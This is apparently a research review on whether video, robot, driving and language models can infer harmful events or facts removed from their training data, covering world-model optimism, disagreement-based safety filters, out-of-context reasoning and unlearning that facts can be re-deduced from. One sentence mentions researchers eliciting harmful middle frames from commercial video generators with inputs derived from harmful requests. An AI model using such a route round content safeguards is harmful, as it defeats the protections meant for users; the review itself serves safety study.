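The tests so far produce answers in words. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators without judging their videos, by measuring how improbable real clips are under each model when played backwards. Most current generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from video. A larger error in estimating the noise in a clip means, roughly, that the model assigns that clip a lower probability. Xie and colleagues added identical noise to the forward and reversed versions of 1,232 clips and compared the errors of 13 open models on the two versions. A model that has learned how events unfold should make larger errors on the reversed version, in which, for example, a shattered vase reassembles itself around a hammer.

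The best model, LTX-Video-2B, made larger errors on the reversed version for 58.9 percent of clips. Seven of the 13 models were below 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. People identified the reversed version 79.1 percent of the time, with clips they were unsure about counted as half right.

A model might detect that a clip is reversed only because people rarely walk backwards. To isolate cause and effect, Xie and colleagues had a Gemini model pick out the clips in which one event visibly causes another. For people and for each generator, they then subtracted the score on the remaining clips from the score on these. The difference was 8.7 percentage points for people and 5.9 for Wan2.1-14B, the highest of any generator. It was slightly negative for LTX-Video-2B, the generator that was best at detecting reversal. Xie and colleagues conclude that a model can perceive the direction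 of time without understanding causes.

The conclusion seems right, but the measurements are noisy. HunyuanVideo scored 86.5 percent on clips of human actions but only 25.8 percent on general everyday clips. A model that had learned nothing about time would score around 50, so the lower score suggests the errors also reflect something else, perhaps how smoothly the picture changes. Subtracting one group's result from the other's removes this effect only if it is equally strong in both. The two groups contain almost the same amount of motion, which makes this more likely. The ranking of the 13 models agreed fairly well with the judgements of 40 people who compared their videos for causal plausibility. Larger models tended to do better.

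This test requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't run it on commercial generators such as Veo. It also doesn't involve filling a gap. Safety researchers have found that commercial video generators can produce harmful middle frames between harmless-looking start and end states, but they derived those states from harmful requests, so the finding doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

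### Causal inference or a familiar sequence

A model could infer the kitchen fire in two ways. It might use what it has learned about how hot oil ignites and how flames leave soot on a wall. Or it might have been trained on many videos that go from an unattended pan to a fire engine, and fill in what usually happens in between. In a familiar situation both methods give the same answer. The difference matters for premise 3 because deleting those videos would stop a model that relies on recall from inferring the fire, but a model that has learned how heat and oil behave might still infer it.

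Most of these tests can't distinguish causal reasoning from knowledge of what usually happens. The written stories are about everyday life. Anyone who knows that people throw frisbees repeatedly can fill the gap in the frisbee video without reasoning about causes. Chang and colleagues also tested their system on cooking videos, where knowing the usual order of steps in a recipe would help a lot.

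*Black Swan* does better, and uses unusual events for this reason. *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026), a competition based on the same clips, says that it wants models to "reason instead of recall". The test does catch some cases where a model recalls instead. In one clip a garbage truck lifts a tree, and the right answer is that the truck malfunctions and drops it. GPT-4o chose the option in which the truck parks and collects trash from a green bin, so it missed the damage by relying on what garbage trucks normally do.

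A correct answer on *Black Swan* is harder to interpret because, as Chinchure and colleagues acknowledge, some models may have trained on similar clips. "Fail" videos also follow conventions, and a model trained on enough of them will predict that anyone on a trampoline will land badly. GPT-4o's score did drop from 67.1 to 57.0 percent on an especially unpredictable set of clips. However, every explanation the annotator gave for these clips turned out to be false once the middle of the video was visible, so the answers scored as correct were also false. The drop may partly mean that GPT-4o's guesses differed from the annotators'.

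*YoCausal* can detect whether a model is more sensitive to reversal when a clip shows a cause and its effect, but it can't establish why. A model trained on many clips of glasses breaking and none of glasses reassembling would assign a low probability to the reversed clip even if it had learned nothing about what makes glass break.

A more revealing test would change one detail that matters to the cause and keep everything else familiar. If the pan on the stove held water instead of oil, a model that inferred the cause from the scene should give a much lower probability that the pan started the fire. If that probability stayed high, the model would probably be relying on recall.

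## World models trained without failures predict success

Another way to test whether a model relies on recall is to delete every example of some kind of harm from its training data and see what it predicts. Robotics and driving researchers have come close to running this experiment by accident, because robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations and the cars that collect driving data hardly ever crash. Models trained on these recordings often predict success for actions that fail. Researchers call this tendency optimism, and it is the best evidence that models don't automatically infer harmful events.

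### A car that jumps to safety

In the simplest case, a toy example, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that can only steer, described in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. The car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data never showed it entering the rectangle. The researchers then gave the model steering commands that would take the car into the rectangle. The predicted images showed the car reaching the rectangle and then abruptly appearing somewhere safe.

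A car that keeps driving towards a rectangle ends up inside it, and a model that had learned how cars move in general could have predicted that. This model had apparently learned only how the car moves where it had data, so premise 3 of the argument, that a model can infer harmful events that are missing from its training data, was false here.

A latent safety filter, the usual protection, relies on the world model's predictions, so the same mistake would make it allow these steering commands.

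### Disagreement as a warning

Seo and colleagues looked for a sign that the model had no basis for its prediction, rather than trying to teach it what happens inside the rectangle. Alongside the world model, they trained several extra predictors on the same data, each from a different random starting point, to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The predictors learn roughly the same thing where there is plenty of data, but their predictions diverge where there is none, because no training examples there push them toward the same answer.

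Predictions can also be spread out because the world itself is unpredictable. On ice, for example, a car might slide either way, and every well-trained predictor should give the same wide range of outcomes. Seo and colleagues therefore needed a measure that ignores this kind of spread. If the $K$ predictors give the distributions $f_1, \dots, f_K$, and $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is, their measure of disagreement is

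$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(f_k)$$

The first term is the spread of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average spread of the individual predictions. On the ice the two are equal, so $u$ is zero. If each predictor gives a narrow range for the car's position but the ranges are far apart, the pooled spread is much larger than the average spread, so $u$ is high.

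The filter also needs a threshold above which $u$ counts as danger. The researchers set it by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to control how often a particular kind of error occurs. They keep some recorded drives out of training and calculate $u$ at every step of each one. For each drive, they take a value near the top of its range, which leaves out a few noisy steps. They choose a threshold that only a small share of these drives exceed. With 99 held-out drives and an allowance of 10 percent, the threshold would be the 90th smallest value, and a new drive of the same kind would have at most a 10 percent chance of exceeding it.

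This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar drives, but not how many real dangers the filter misses, because the researchers have no examples of those dangers to calibrate on.

The filter worked well on the toy car. In one test, the hazard was everything beyond a certain distance from a centre line, and none of the 1,000 training drives had gone there. The filter correctly classified 93 percent of the states from which the car could stay safe and 95 percent of those from which it couldn't. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut its accuracy on the unsafe states to 43 percent, so calibration matters a lot. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked unusual caught 56 percent of the unsafe states, which makes sense because a car predicted to jump to safety ends up in an ordinary place.

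In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41 percent of attempts with no filter, 30 percent with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20 percent with the one that also used disagreement. The extra caution also raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1 to 8 percent. These filters had some failures in their training data. With another filter, which learned only from successes and treated anything unfamiliar as a failure, the arm failed 28 percent of the time. Detecting novelty seems to be a poor substitute for training on examples of failure.

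Still, the filter keeps the car out of the rectangle without assigning any probability to a crash there, because it detects only that the predictors disagree. This might appeal to a developer who wants a robot to be careful but never to infer an accident. However, the filter would also steer the robot away from harmless novelties. It also doesn't help when the predictors agree on something false, and Seo and colleagues warn that a model can be wrong even about situations that resemble its training data.

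### Failing actions that score as successes

Models of real robots make the same mistake, though less dramatically. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested released models from two families. One of these, Cosmos Policy, predicts what a robot will observe and outputs a value, a number that should be higher when the robot is heading for success. The researchers counted a prediction as optimistic if the model gave a failing series of actions a value above 0.5.

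To produce failures, they took recordings of successful tasks and altered the robot's commands from some point onwards, for example by loosening its grip, tilting its wrist, or making it let go too early, each at several strengths. They ran every altered version in a simulator to see whether it failed, because a robot with a slightly tilted wrist may still manage the task. They then trained the model further on its original data plus all the altered runs, including those that succeeded.

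The main test used 484 failures held out of this extra training. A model given the same amount of extra training on the original data alone assigned a value above 0.5 to 80 percent of them. Training on the altered runs lowered this share to between 30 and 43 percent across four training runs.

A model can also reduce its optimism by predicting failure every time. On a different set of tasks, the original model gave only 2.5 percent of failures a value above 0.5, but it also gave almost every success a value below 0.5. A more informative measure is how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. In the main test, this happened 49.5 percent of the time with the original data alone, which is no better than chance, and 74.3 percent of the time after one of the runs with failures. The original model's values therefore carried practically no information about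 whether these actions would work, so its problem went beyond a general bias towards good outcomes.

The improvement came with more false alarms. The share of successful runs that the model scored as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent.

Xu and colleagues also worked with a physical robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They used the other family, Ctrl-World, which predicts video, and measured whether the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. After further training on successes alone, the model predicted success-like outcomes for 27 of 30 failing action sequences (90 percent). With 90 failed runs and 24 altered but successful ones added to the training data, it did so for 10 of 30 (33 percent). In one example, the robot let go of the cup, but a model trained only on successes predicted that the robot would keep holding it.

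The automatic measure probably exaggerates the problem. Three people watched predictions for 15 of the failing sequences. They judged that 8 showed success when the model had trained only on successes, and that none did when it had trained on failures too. The automatic measure's counts were 13 and 6. By both counts, the model wrongly predicted success less often after training on failures too, but the evidence covers only one robot and a small number of demonstrations.

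### Why altered successes taught more than fresh failures

Failures collected by letting a robot try tasks helped much less than failures made by altering successful runs. Xu and colleagues compared two models, each trained with 140 failures of one kind. Both had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 altered runs that had succeeded, and the same amount of training.

| Added to the original training data | Failures with a value above 0.5 | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
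|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Fresh failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Failures from altered successes | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Fresh failures made the model more pessimistic about everything, while altered successes lowered the values of failing actions and left the others almost alone.

A short proof in the paper suggests why. If each situation in the training data comes with only one action, a model that predicts the outcome from the situation alone can fit the data just as well as one that also considers the action. For example, if a robot drops a cup in one kitchen and carries a plate safely in another, the model can learn to predict a drop whenever it sees the first kitchen. An altered success removes this shortcut, because the scene and the opening movements are identical in both versions and only the later commands differ.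 About half of the fresh failures had a matching success from the same starting position, but the robot's movements differed from the first step, which makes it harder to tell what caused the failure.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, as Xu and colleagues point out. Moreover, the test failures were made by altering successes in the same ways as in training, which presumably favoured the model that had trained on similar failures.

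The experiment also suggests that optimism doesn't come simply from a lack of failures. The original training data already contained some failures, and showing them to the model more often left optimism at 78 percent. Harmful events in the data may do little to help a model predict harm if nothing shows which action made the difference. A developer who wants to keep a model from inferring harmful events might therefore gain more by removing the contrasts that show this than by removing every accident.

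Cosmos Policy chooses actions as well as predicting their results, so training it on failures can also affect what a robot does. On a set of simulated household tasks, 5,000 steps of training that included failed grasps reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17. Most of the loss disappeared with longer training. When the researchers stopped the model from learning to reproduce the actions in failed runs, it opened the drawer 20 times instead of 17, so it may have been copying some of the clumsy movements as well as learning their consequences.

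### A lift that should fail

Xu and colleagues took their list of alterations from *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests how faithfully world models predict the results of a robot's actions. In one case, the instruction says that a robot tries to lift a milk carton from a plate "but failed". The video generator Wan 2.2 instead produced a convincing video of the robot lifting the carton.

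Wan 2.2 depicted a success even though the prompt stated the failure, so the error is more than a missing inference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a bias toward success strong enough to override the prompt, though it might just be bad at following that part of an instruction.

Their main experiment gives each model two versions of a task, one normal and one with an alteration that should make it fail. A vision-language model then compares late frames from the two videos. If the object ends up in much the same place in both, the model's prediction does not reflect the alteration. DreamDojo, a robot world model with 2 billion parameters, reflected the alteration in 48.7 percent of cases. After further training on successful demonstrations, it completed 92 percent of normal tasks, up from 14 percent, but reflected only 23.1 percent of the alterations. A larger version,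 with 14 billion parameters, did worse, reflecting 12.8 percent both before and after the same training.

Some of these apparently optimistic predictions may be correct. Yang and colleagues assume that each alteration makes the task fail. But when Xu and colleagues tested similar alterations in a simulator, some of them mild, 1,196 of the 1,680 runs in their test set succeeded. On the physical arm, however, every run failed under three of the four kinds of alteration they tried.

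### Half a second before a crash

The same problem is easier to judge with a full-sized car, because the real outcome is on video. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that driving datasets leave out many dangerous moments as well as crashes. When a dangerous moment is recorded, the driver usually brakes or swerves in time, so a model learns what follows such moments mostly from cases that ended well.

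The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of real accidents and gave each model one frame from shortly before the impact, along with the path the car went on to take. They checked by eye whether the predicted video contained a collision. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, predicted a collision in 9 percent and 12 percent of cases, respectively. Half a second leaves hardly any time for events to turn out differently, so uncertainty about the future can't explain the misses.

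The predicted videos most often avoided the crash by having the camera car depart from the path the model was given for it, for instance by stopping. In others, the vehicle in front matched the camera car's speed so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. In one video, a van crossing the road vanished.

The researchers then trained a new model on a mixture of routine driving and real accidents, including 6,194 crash clips. It predicted a collision in 86 percent of the same cases. They also changed the training objective to give extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, so the accident footage may not explain all of the improvement.

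The new model rarely predicted collisions in uneventful driving. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from the nuScenes dataset, no model had a false-collision rate above 1 percent. On 50 uneventful clips from the same source as the accident videos, the new model predicted a collision in 8 percent and the older ones in 2 percent. The new model's 8 percent is much lower than 86 percent, so it wasn't just reacting to the look of dashcam footage.

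But even a 1 percent rate would be far too high for a car that makes such predictions all day, since real collisions are much rarer. About 40 percent of the distinct clips in the new model's training data showed a crash. Training on such a mixture can teach a model to recognise an imminent collision without teaching it how often collisions happen. A developer who needed accurate probabilities would have to correct for the difference between the crash rate in the training data and the rate on real roads.

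Better predictions led to better choices in a test with a research van and a pedestrian dummy. A program scored the predicted results of driving on and of braking, then picked the option with the higher score. Before the dummy began to cross, the program correctly chose to drive on every time with Vista and 90 percent of the time with the new model. Its mistakes with the new model were all to brake slightly early. Once the dummy was crossing, the program chose to brake every time with the new model but only 30 percent of the time with Vista.

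### Where the errors fall

Vista does well enough in ordinary traffic. Someone who tested it only on uneventful drives would see realistic video and few false collisions, and would have no reason to suspect that it misses nine in ten imminent crashes. So a model can predict routine events well and rarely predict harm. Its errors are concentrated in situations where harm is likely, which is where suppressing a harmful inference reduces accuracy the most and where a driver most needs a warning.

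This kind of optimism also gives a developer little control. Nobody chose which collisions Vista would fail to predict, and its output doesn't distinguish a clear road from one where the van has vanished. The disagreement method can flag some of these cases, but only by having the system treat them as dangerous.

Another reason not to count on optimism to prevent harmful inference is that all of these experiments test forward prediction, whereas in gap inference the model also sees what happened afterwards. Strong evidence can still lead an optimistic model to the right answer. In the kitchen example, suppose a model puts the chance of a fire at 0.02 percent instead of 2 percent, but correctly predicts what a kitchen looks like after one. The products in Bayes' rule are then 0.00006 for a fire and about 0.00001 for no fire, so the model would still give a fire a probability of about 86 percent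 once it saw the black wall and the fire crew.

For missing data to block that inference, the model would have to assign fires almost no probability or not have learned what they leave behind. Both may well have been true of the toy car's model and the purple rectangle, but it is less clear that both are true of a driving model. Vista might predict that the van will miss, yet infer a collision if it were also given a later image of the van with a crushed door. None of these studies tested this.

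### Models with broad training

A general-purpose video generator has presumably trained on many videos of people dropping things. Crashes may even be overrepresented in its training data, since few people upload uneventful dashcam footage. A lack of failures in the data is therefore less likely to make such a model predict success too often. It could still do so because successes are more common than failures, or because its developers later trained it on a narrower set of recordings.

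Results varied widely among the general video generators in *MiraBench*. Wan 2.1 reflected 87.2 percent of the alterations that should cause failure, and Wan 2.2 reflected 56.4 percent. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every normal task but reflected only 35.9 percent of the alterations. The robot models that receive motor commands reflected between 12.8 and 48.7 percent, so broad training might help.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the general models got the alterations in words. Some prompts explicitly described the robot letting go of an apple before reaching the crate, while the robot models had to infer this from a list of numbers. One model, Cosmos-GR1, was tested both ways and scored 15.4 percent with motor commands and 30.8 percent with words. A model whose videos are erratic can also get a high score just because its two versions differ, and Yang and colleagues caution that Wan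 2.1's videos were often physically implausible. For Happy Horse, another general model, the automatic judge found only a third of the cases that people had marked as optimistic. These results show that broad training doesn't eliminate optimism, but they don't reliably measure how much remains.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) tested six existing models on 100 successful and 100 failed robot runs. By most measures, all six predicted the failed runs less accurately. The gap was fairly modest for Cosmos 3, a model trained broadly on language, video and actions, whose squared pixel error was about 1.5 times as large on the failed runs. Some of the difference in accuracy may be unrelated to failure, because the successful runs came from a public dataset and the failed ones from a separate set of robot executions.

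Tu and colleagues' own model shows how a developer can add knowledge of failures without footage of them. They started from Cosmos 3 and trained it on ordinary recordings of robots and human hands. They then altered the commands in successful runs, as Xu and colleagues had, but never carried out the altered commands. The model generated four videos for each one, and an automatic system rewarded videos that matched the command and looked physically plausible. A Gemini model wrote and applied the plausibility checklist, which penalised videos where objects float or pass through each other, but not videos where the robot fails at its task.

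The finished model was almost as accurate on failed runs as on successful ones. Most of that accuracy came from training on ordinary recordings, and the later training on altered commands improved the results only slightly. GPT-5 also judged how often robots succeeded in the model's videos. Across six robot control systems, these success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones.

So removing failures from the footage does much less to keep a model like this from predicting them than it does for the toy car's model. It can still learn how objects fall and slip by training on recordings of successful tasks. It can also learn from a second model that assesses what is physically possible, and that model may have trained on all the accidents the developer removed.

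## Facts removed from language models can be deduced again

Even if a developer deletes every report of a kitchen fire from the training data, a language model might still infer the fire from related records that remain. Researchers have tested this with much simpler facts, such as which city a made-up name stands for or who someone's mother is.

The ability being tested is out-of-context reasoning, which means using information spread over the training data to reach conclusions that no single document states. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model immediately answers Camilo José Cela, it has presumably combined Swift's birth year with that year's winner without writing either step down.

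### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover a dangerous fact from scattered hints after a developer had censored it. As a harmless stand-in, they gave Paris the name "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on statements of its distance and direction from other cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney. The other cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. None of the training examples identified City 50337 as Paris.

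São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos got code names too. The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 percent of the time. The baseline was how often they gave the same answer to a question about a different code name. A model that had learned the five cities, but not which code name belonged to which, would score 20 percent. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent.

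The models seem to have made the inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same statements in the prompt and didn't let GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of these it was no better at predicting the kind of data it had trained on, so its advantage probably came from better inference. After training on inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could often state a simple rule such as "add 14", but it struggled with more complicated formulas. When the examples came from two unnamed rules mixed together, it beat the baseline but seldom identified the pair. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that such inference was unreliable on complex structures, and that models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. Both models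 are now several generations old, so the second conclusion may no longer hold.

Their training sets also consisted almost entirely of clues, whereas ordinary text contains a few clues among mostly irrelevant material. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tests something closer to ordinary training. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers set aside the sentences that directly demonstrate it and found the 60,000 remaining sentences that most influence how well a model handles it. In all 15 cases, models retrained without those 60,000 sentences did worse on the phenomenon than models retrained without a matched random group. Indirect evidence therefore matters in ordinary text, but grammar is an easy case because every sentence contains some evidence about it, while a single kitchen fire leaves far fewer traces.

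### What the model learns about City 50337

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training in Google's Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They found that much of its effect came from adding roughly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. For the code-named cities, they trained such a vector directly and added it wherever the code name appeared, without changing the rest of the model. Gemma could then answer some questions about the real city.

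They suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, linked to everything else it knows about the city, and that training only has to connect the code name to it. This would explain how a model trained on distances can answer questions about food. It also makes the original result less impressive, because the model is picking out a city it already knows, which it couldn't have done if its developer had removed Tokyo altogether.

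The explanation is incomplete, because the trained vectors looked very different from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's representations of the real name and the code name. The ability was also fragile. When the researchers adapted all of Gemma's layers, the model could hardly identify the city, and adapting a single middle layer worked only moderately well.

### Clues in the prompt, explanations from training

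In the city experiment, the clues were in the training data, but a world model that fills a gap gets its clues in the prompt, as boundary states, and must draw the explanation from what it learned in training. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested this arrangement in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They trained GPT-4o on hundreds of questions and answers describing three invented chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only yes or no and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

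They then showed GPT-4o a conversation in which it appeared to have replied in German, and asked for its name. It answered Pangolin at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with no conversation. It failed with the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed with all three. One success in six is weak evidence, especially because Pangolin was already GPT-4o's most common guess.

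A second experiment had slightly better results. The researchers trained GPT-4o over seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had first learned the chatbots' descriptions got as far in four rounds as an ordinary copy did in seven, so the descriptions apparently helped it work out what the training was for.

GPT-4o may have only associated German with the name Pangolin. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same process of association produces both correct and false deductions. If so, a model that infers a deleted event may sometimes infer one that never happened. For a developer worried about a model inferring assaults, a false inference could be worse than a correct one.

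### How many steps a model can take silently

Reconstructing an event from an insurance claim and a road closure notice would take several steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts they had just learned unless they wrote out their reasoning. They sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and they already knew the other.

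Newer models do better, at least with familiar facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent.

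The number of layers in a model seems to limit how many steps of deduction it can take without writing them out. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained small models to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and if-then rules. The training puzzles needed at most six steps. As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, the models' immediate answers became about as accurate as the answers they reached by writing out each step. On puzzles longer than those in training, writing out the steps still worked better. The puzzles contained all the necessary facts, so the results don't show how well a model chains together facts that it has to recall from training.

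Most current models can reason in writing before they answer, which largely removes this limit. Silent reasoning then matters mainly because nobody can read it. Written reasoning also creates a problem for unlearning, because a model may leave a fact out of its answer but still reconstruct it in its reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore requires unlearning to remove the information's influence from both the reasoning and the final answer.

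### When a fact counts as removed

If a model can work a fact out again, deleting the statement of it achieves little. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, proposed a stricter standard called deep unlearning, under which a fact counts as removed only if it can't be deduced from what remains. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from those facts by applying the rules repeatedly. A method that removes the set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the fact $k$ if

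$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

In their example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. Suppose the model forgets this but still knows two other facts:

- $a$: Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
- $b$: Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

One of the rules is that a man's child is also his wife's child. This can fail in stepfamilies, but it is treated as certain in the test. The model can therefore deduce from $a$ and $b$ that Wyatt is Camila's child. Removing either $a$ or $b$ blocks the deduction.

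Suppose the model also stores $c$, the fact that Xavier's wife is Camila. The target then follows from either $\{a, b\}$ or $\{b, c\}$. Removing $b$ prevents both deductions, but removing only $a$ still leaves the deduction from $\{b, c\}$.

If the model also knows $d$, that Nora is Wyatt's sister, and $e$, that Nora's mother is Camila, it has a second route through $\{d, e\}$. This route shares no facts with the one through $\{a, b\}$, so blocking both requires deleting at least two facts, such as $b$ and $d$.

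In general, if a fact can be deduced in $m$ ways that share no premises, a developer must remove at least $m$ other facts to prevent the model from deducing it. Even that may not be enough, because the model may be able to deduce the removed premises too. For example, if it still knows that Xavier's child is Wyatt, it can recover $b$. Wu and colleagues found that deeply unlearning one fact could require removing more than ten facts.

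Deleting a fact also removes the model's ability to draw other conclusions that depend on it. Without $b$, for example, the model may no longer be able to identify Wyatt's grandfather. If every premise supports five other useful conclusions that the model can't reach in any other way, blocking ten separate routes by deleting one premise from each loses ten facts and 50 conclusions. The developer also has to find every route, because the model can recover the fact through any that remain. A search with a 95 percent chance of finding each route has only about a 60 percent chance of finding all ten.

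### What unlearning methods achieve

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on an invented family tree of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four language models and then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They measured recall, the share of the deletions needed to stop the model from deducing the relationship again that a method made, and accuracy, the share of the other facts that the model kept. Usually more than one set of deletions would be enough, so they compared each method with the set it came closest to completing.

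No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best result came from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the target fact less likely. When the method's recall was at least 0.8, Llama 2 7B kept only 77 percent of the other facts. Most of the lost facts were close to the target. The model kept over 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. Removing the target alone caused little damage.

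A recall of 0.8 is also a generous threshold. Any recall below 1 means the target fact can still be deduced, so by the strict definition these attempts failed despite the damage they did.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether models could still use a supposedly forgotten fact as a step in answering other questions. For instance, a model might no longer name France as Louis Joseph's country of citizenship, but still name the continent that country is on. The researchers wrote questions with six logical structures and applied six unlearning methods to three models. They measured forget quality, the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls after unlearning, so a score of 100 means the model no longer gets anything right.

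The results varied greatly with the form of the question. One method, applied to Llama 3.1 8B, scored 63.5 on questions that chain two facts together but only 27.6 on questions that reason backwards, from a consequence that didn't occur to a cause that can't have been present. Gradient ascent scored 88.6 on the backward questions but 33.3 on questions that require eliminating alternatives. Elimination questions may be easier to guess, which would make forgetting look worse than it is. Still, a developer who tested only direct questions and simple chains could easily conclude wrongly that a fact was gone.

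Qian and colleagues also recovered much of the missing knowledge without giving the models any new information. No method combined thorough removal, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. The method that removed knowledge most thoroughly in one comparison also halved the model's score on a general reasoning test.

#### Cutting the fewest routes

The newest method selects its deletions carefully to limit the damage. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses facts about Harry Potter that models learned in their ordinary training. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still deduce it if it retains the fact that they have the same parents.

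Their method first searches for chains of facts that connect the two people in the target. It prompts the model for facts about each person, and also reads names from the model's internal layers that don't appear in its answers. On Gemma 4 31B, including these hidden names raised the number of usable chains from 828 to 1,376. Another model then discards chains that don't support the target. Finally, the method calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose deletion breaks every remaining chain. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete low-confidence facts.

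The researchers compared this with removing only the target facts and with removing every supporting fact they had found. The table shows the results for 100 targets, using an unlearning technique that trains the model away from the chosen facts while continuing to train it on others. The first score measures how far the model's confidence fell in the weakest link of each chain, and it counts a chain as completely broken if the model answered any link wrongly. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change.

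| Model and facts removed | Chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, none | 0 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.880 |
| Target and all support | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.820 | 0.882 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.816 | 0.886 |
| Gemma 4 31B, none | 0 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Target only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
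| Target and all support | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.748 | 0.662 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.744 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut weakened the chains nearly as much as removing all the support did, and it preserved 89 percent of nearby answers, compared with 61 percent. It also left general knowledge and reasoning almost intact. It was less successful on Gemma, where many chains survived. The search had missed more chains there, finding 1,376 usable ones, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Removing all the support relied on the same incomplete search but still scored 0.999, presumably because it damaged so many neighbouring facts that it also broke chains the search had missed.

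The method also worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for weakening chains across five unlearning techniques fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Removing every report of an injury or assault from a general-purpose model would be a much larger task than removing 200 facts about fictional characters.

### From family trees to kitchen fires

Deducing that Camila is Wyatt's mother is much like inferring a kitchen fire, because in both cases the model combines particular facts with a general rule to reach a conclusion nobody told it. The model may also have several independent ways to reach each conclusion, so removing the most obvious one does little to stop the model from reaching it. These experiments therefore give some support to premise 3, at least when a developer deletes the reports of one event and leaves related records in place.

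The analogy is weaker when it comes to certainty, because removing one premise breaks a deduction completely, whereas evidence for an event usually accumulates. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a particular house had a fire last night, and three independent records are each ten times as likely to exist if there was a fire. Together they raise the probability to about 91 percent. Deleting one record lowers it to about 50 percent, and deleting a second lowers it to about 9 percent. No single deletion makes the fire impossible to infer, so the developer would have to decide how high a probability to tolerate.

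A more serious difference is where the evidence comes from. In the family tests, the premises are inside the model, and a developer can try to remove them. In gap inference, the user supplies the lit stove and the black wall in the prompt, so changing the training data can't remove them. The developer can remove only the general knowledge that connects the two, such as the fact that hot oil ignites and leaves soot. Wu and colleagues removed facts about particular people but left the rules of kinship alone, so their results don't show what else a model would lose if a rule were removed.

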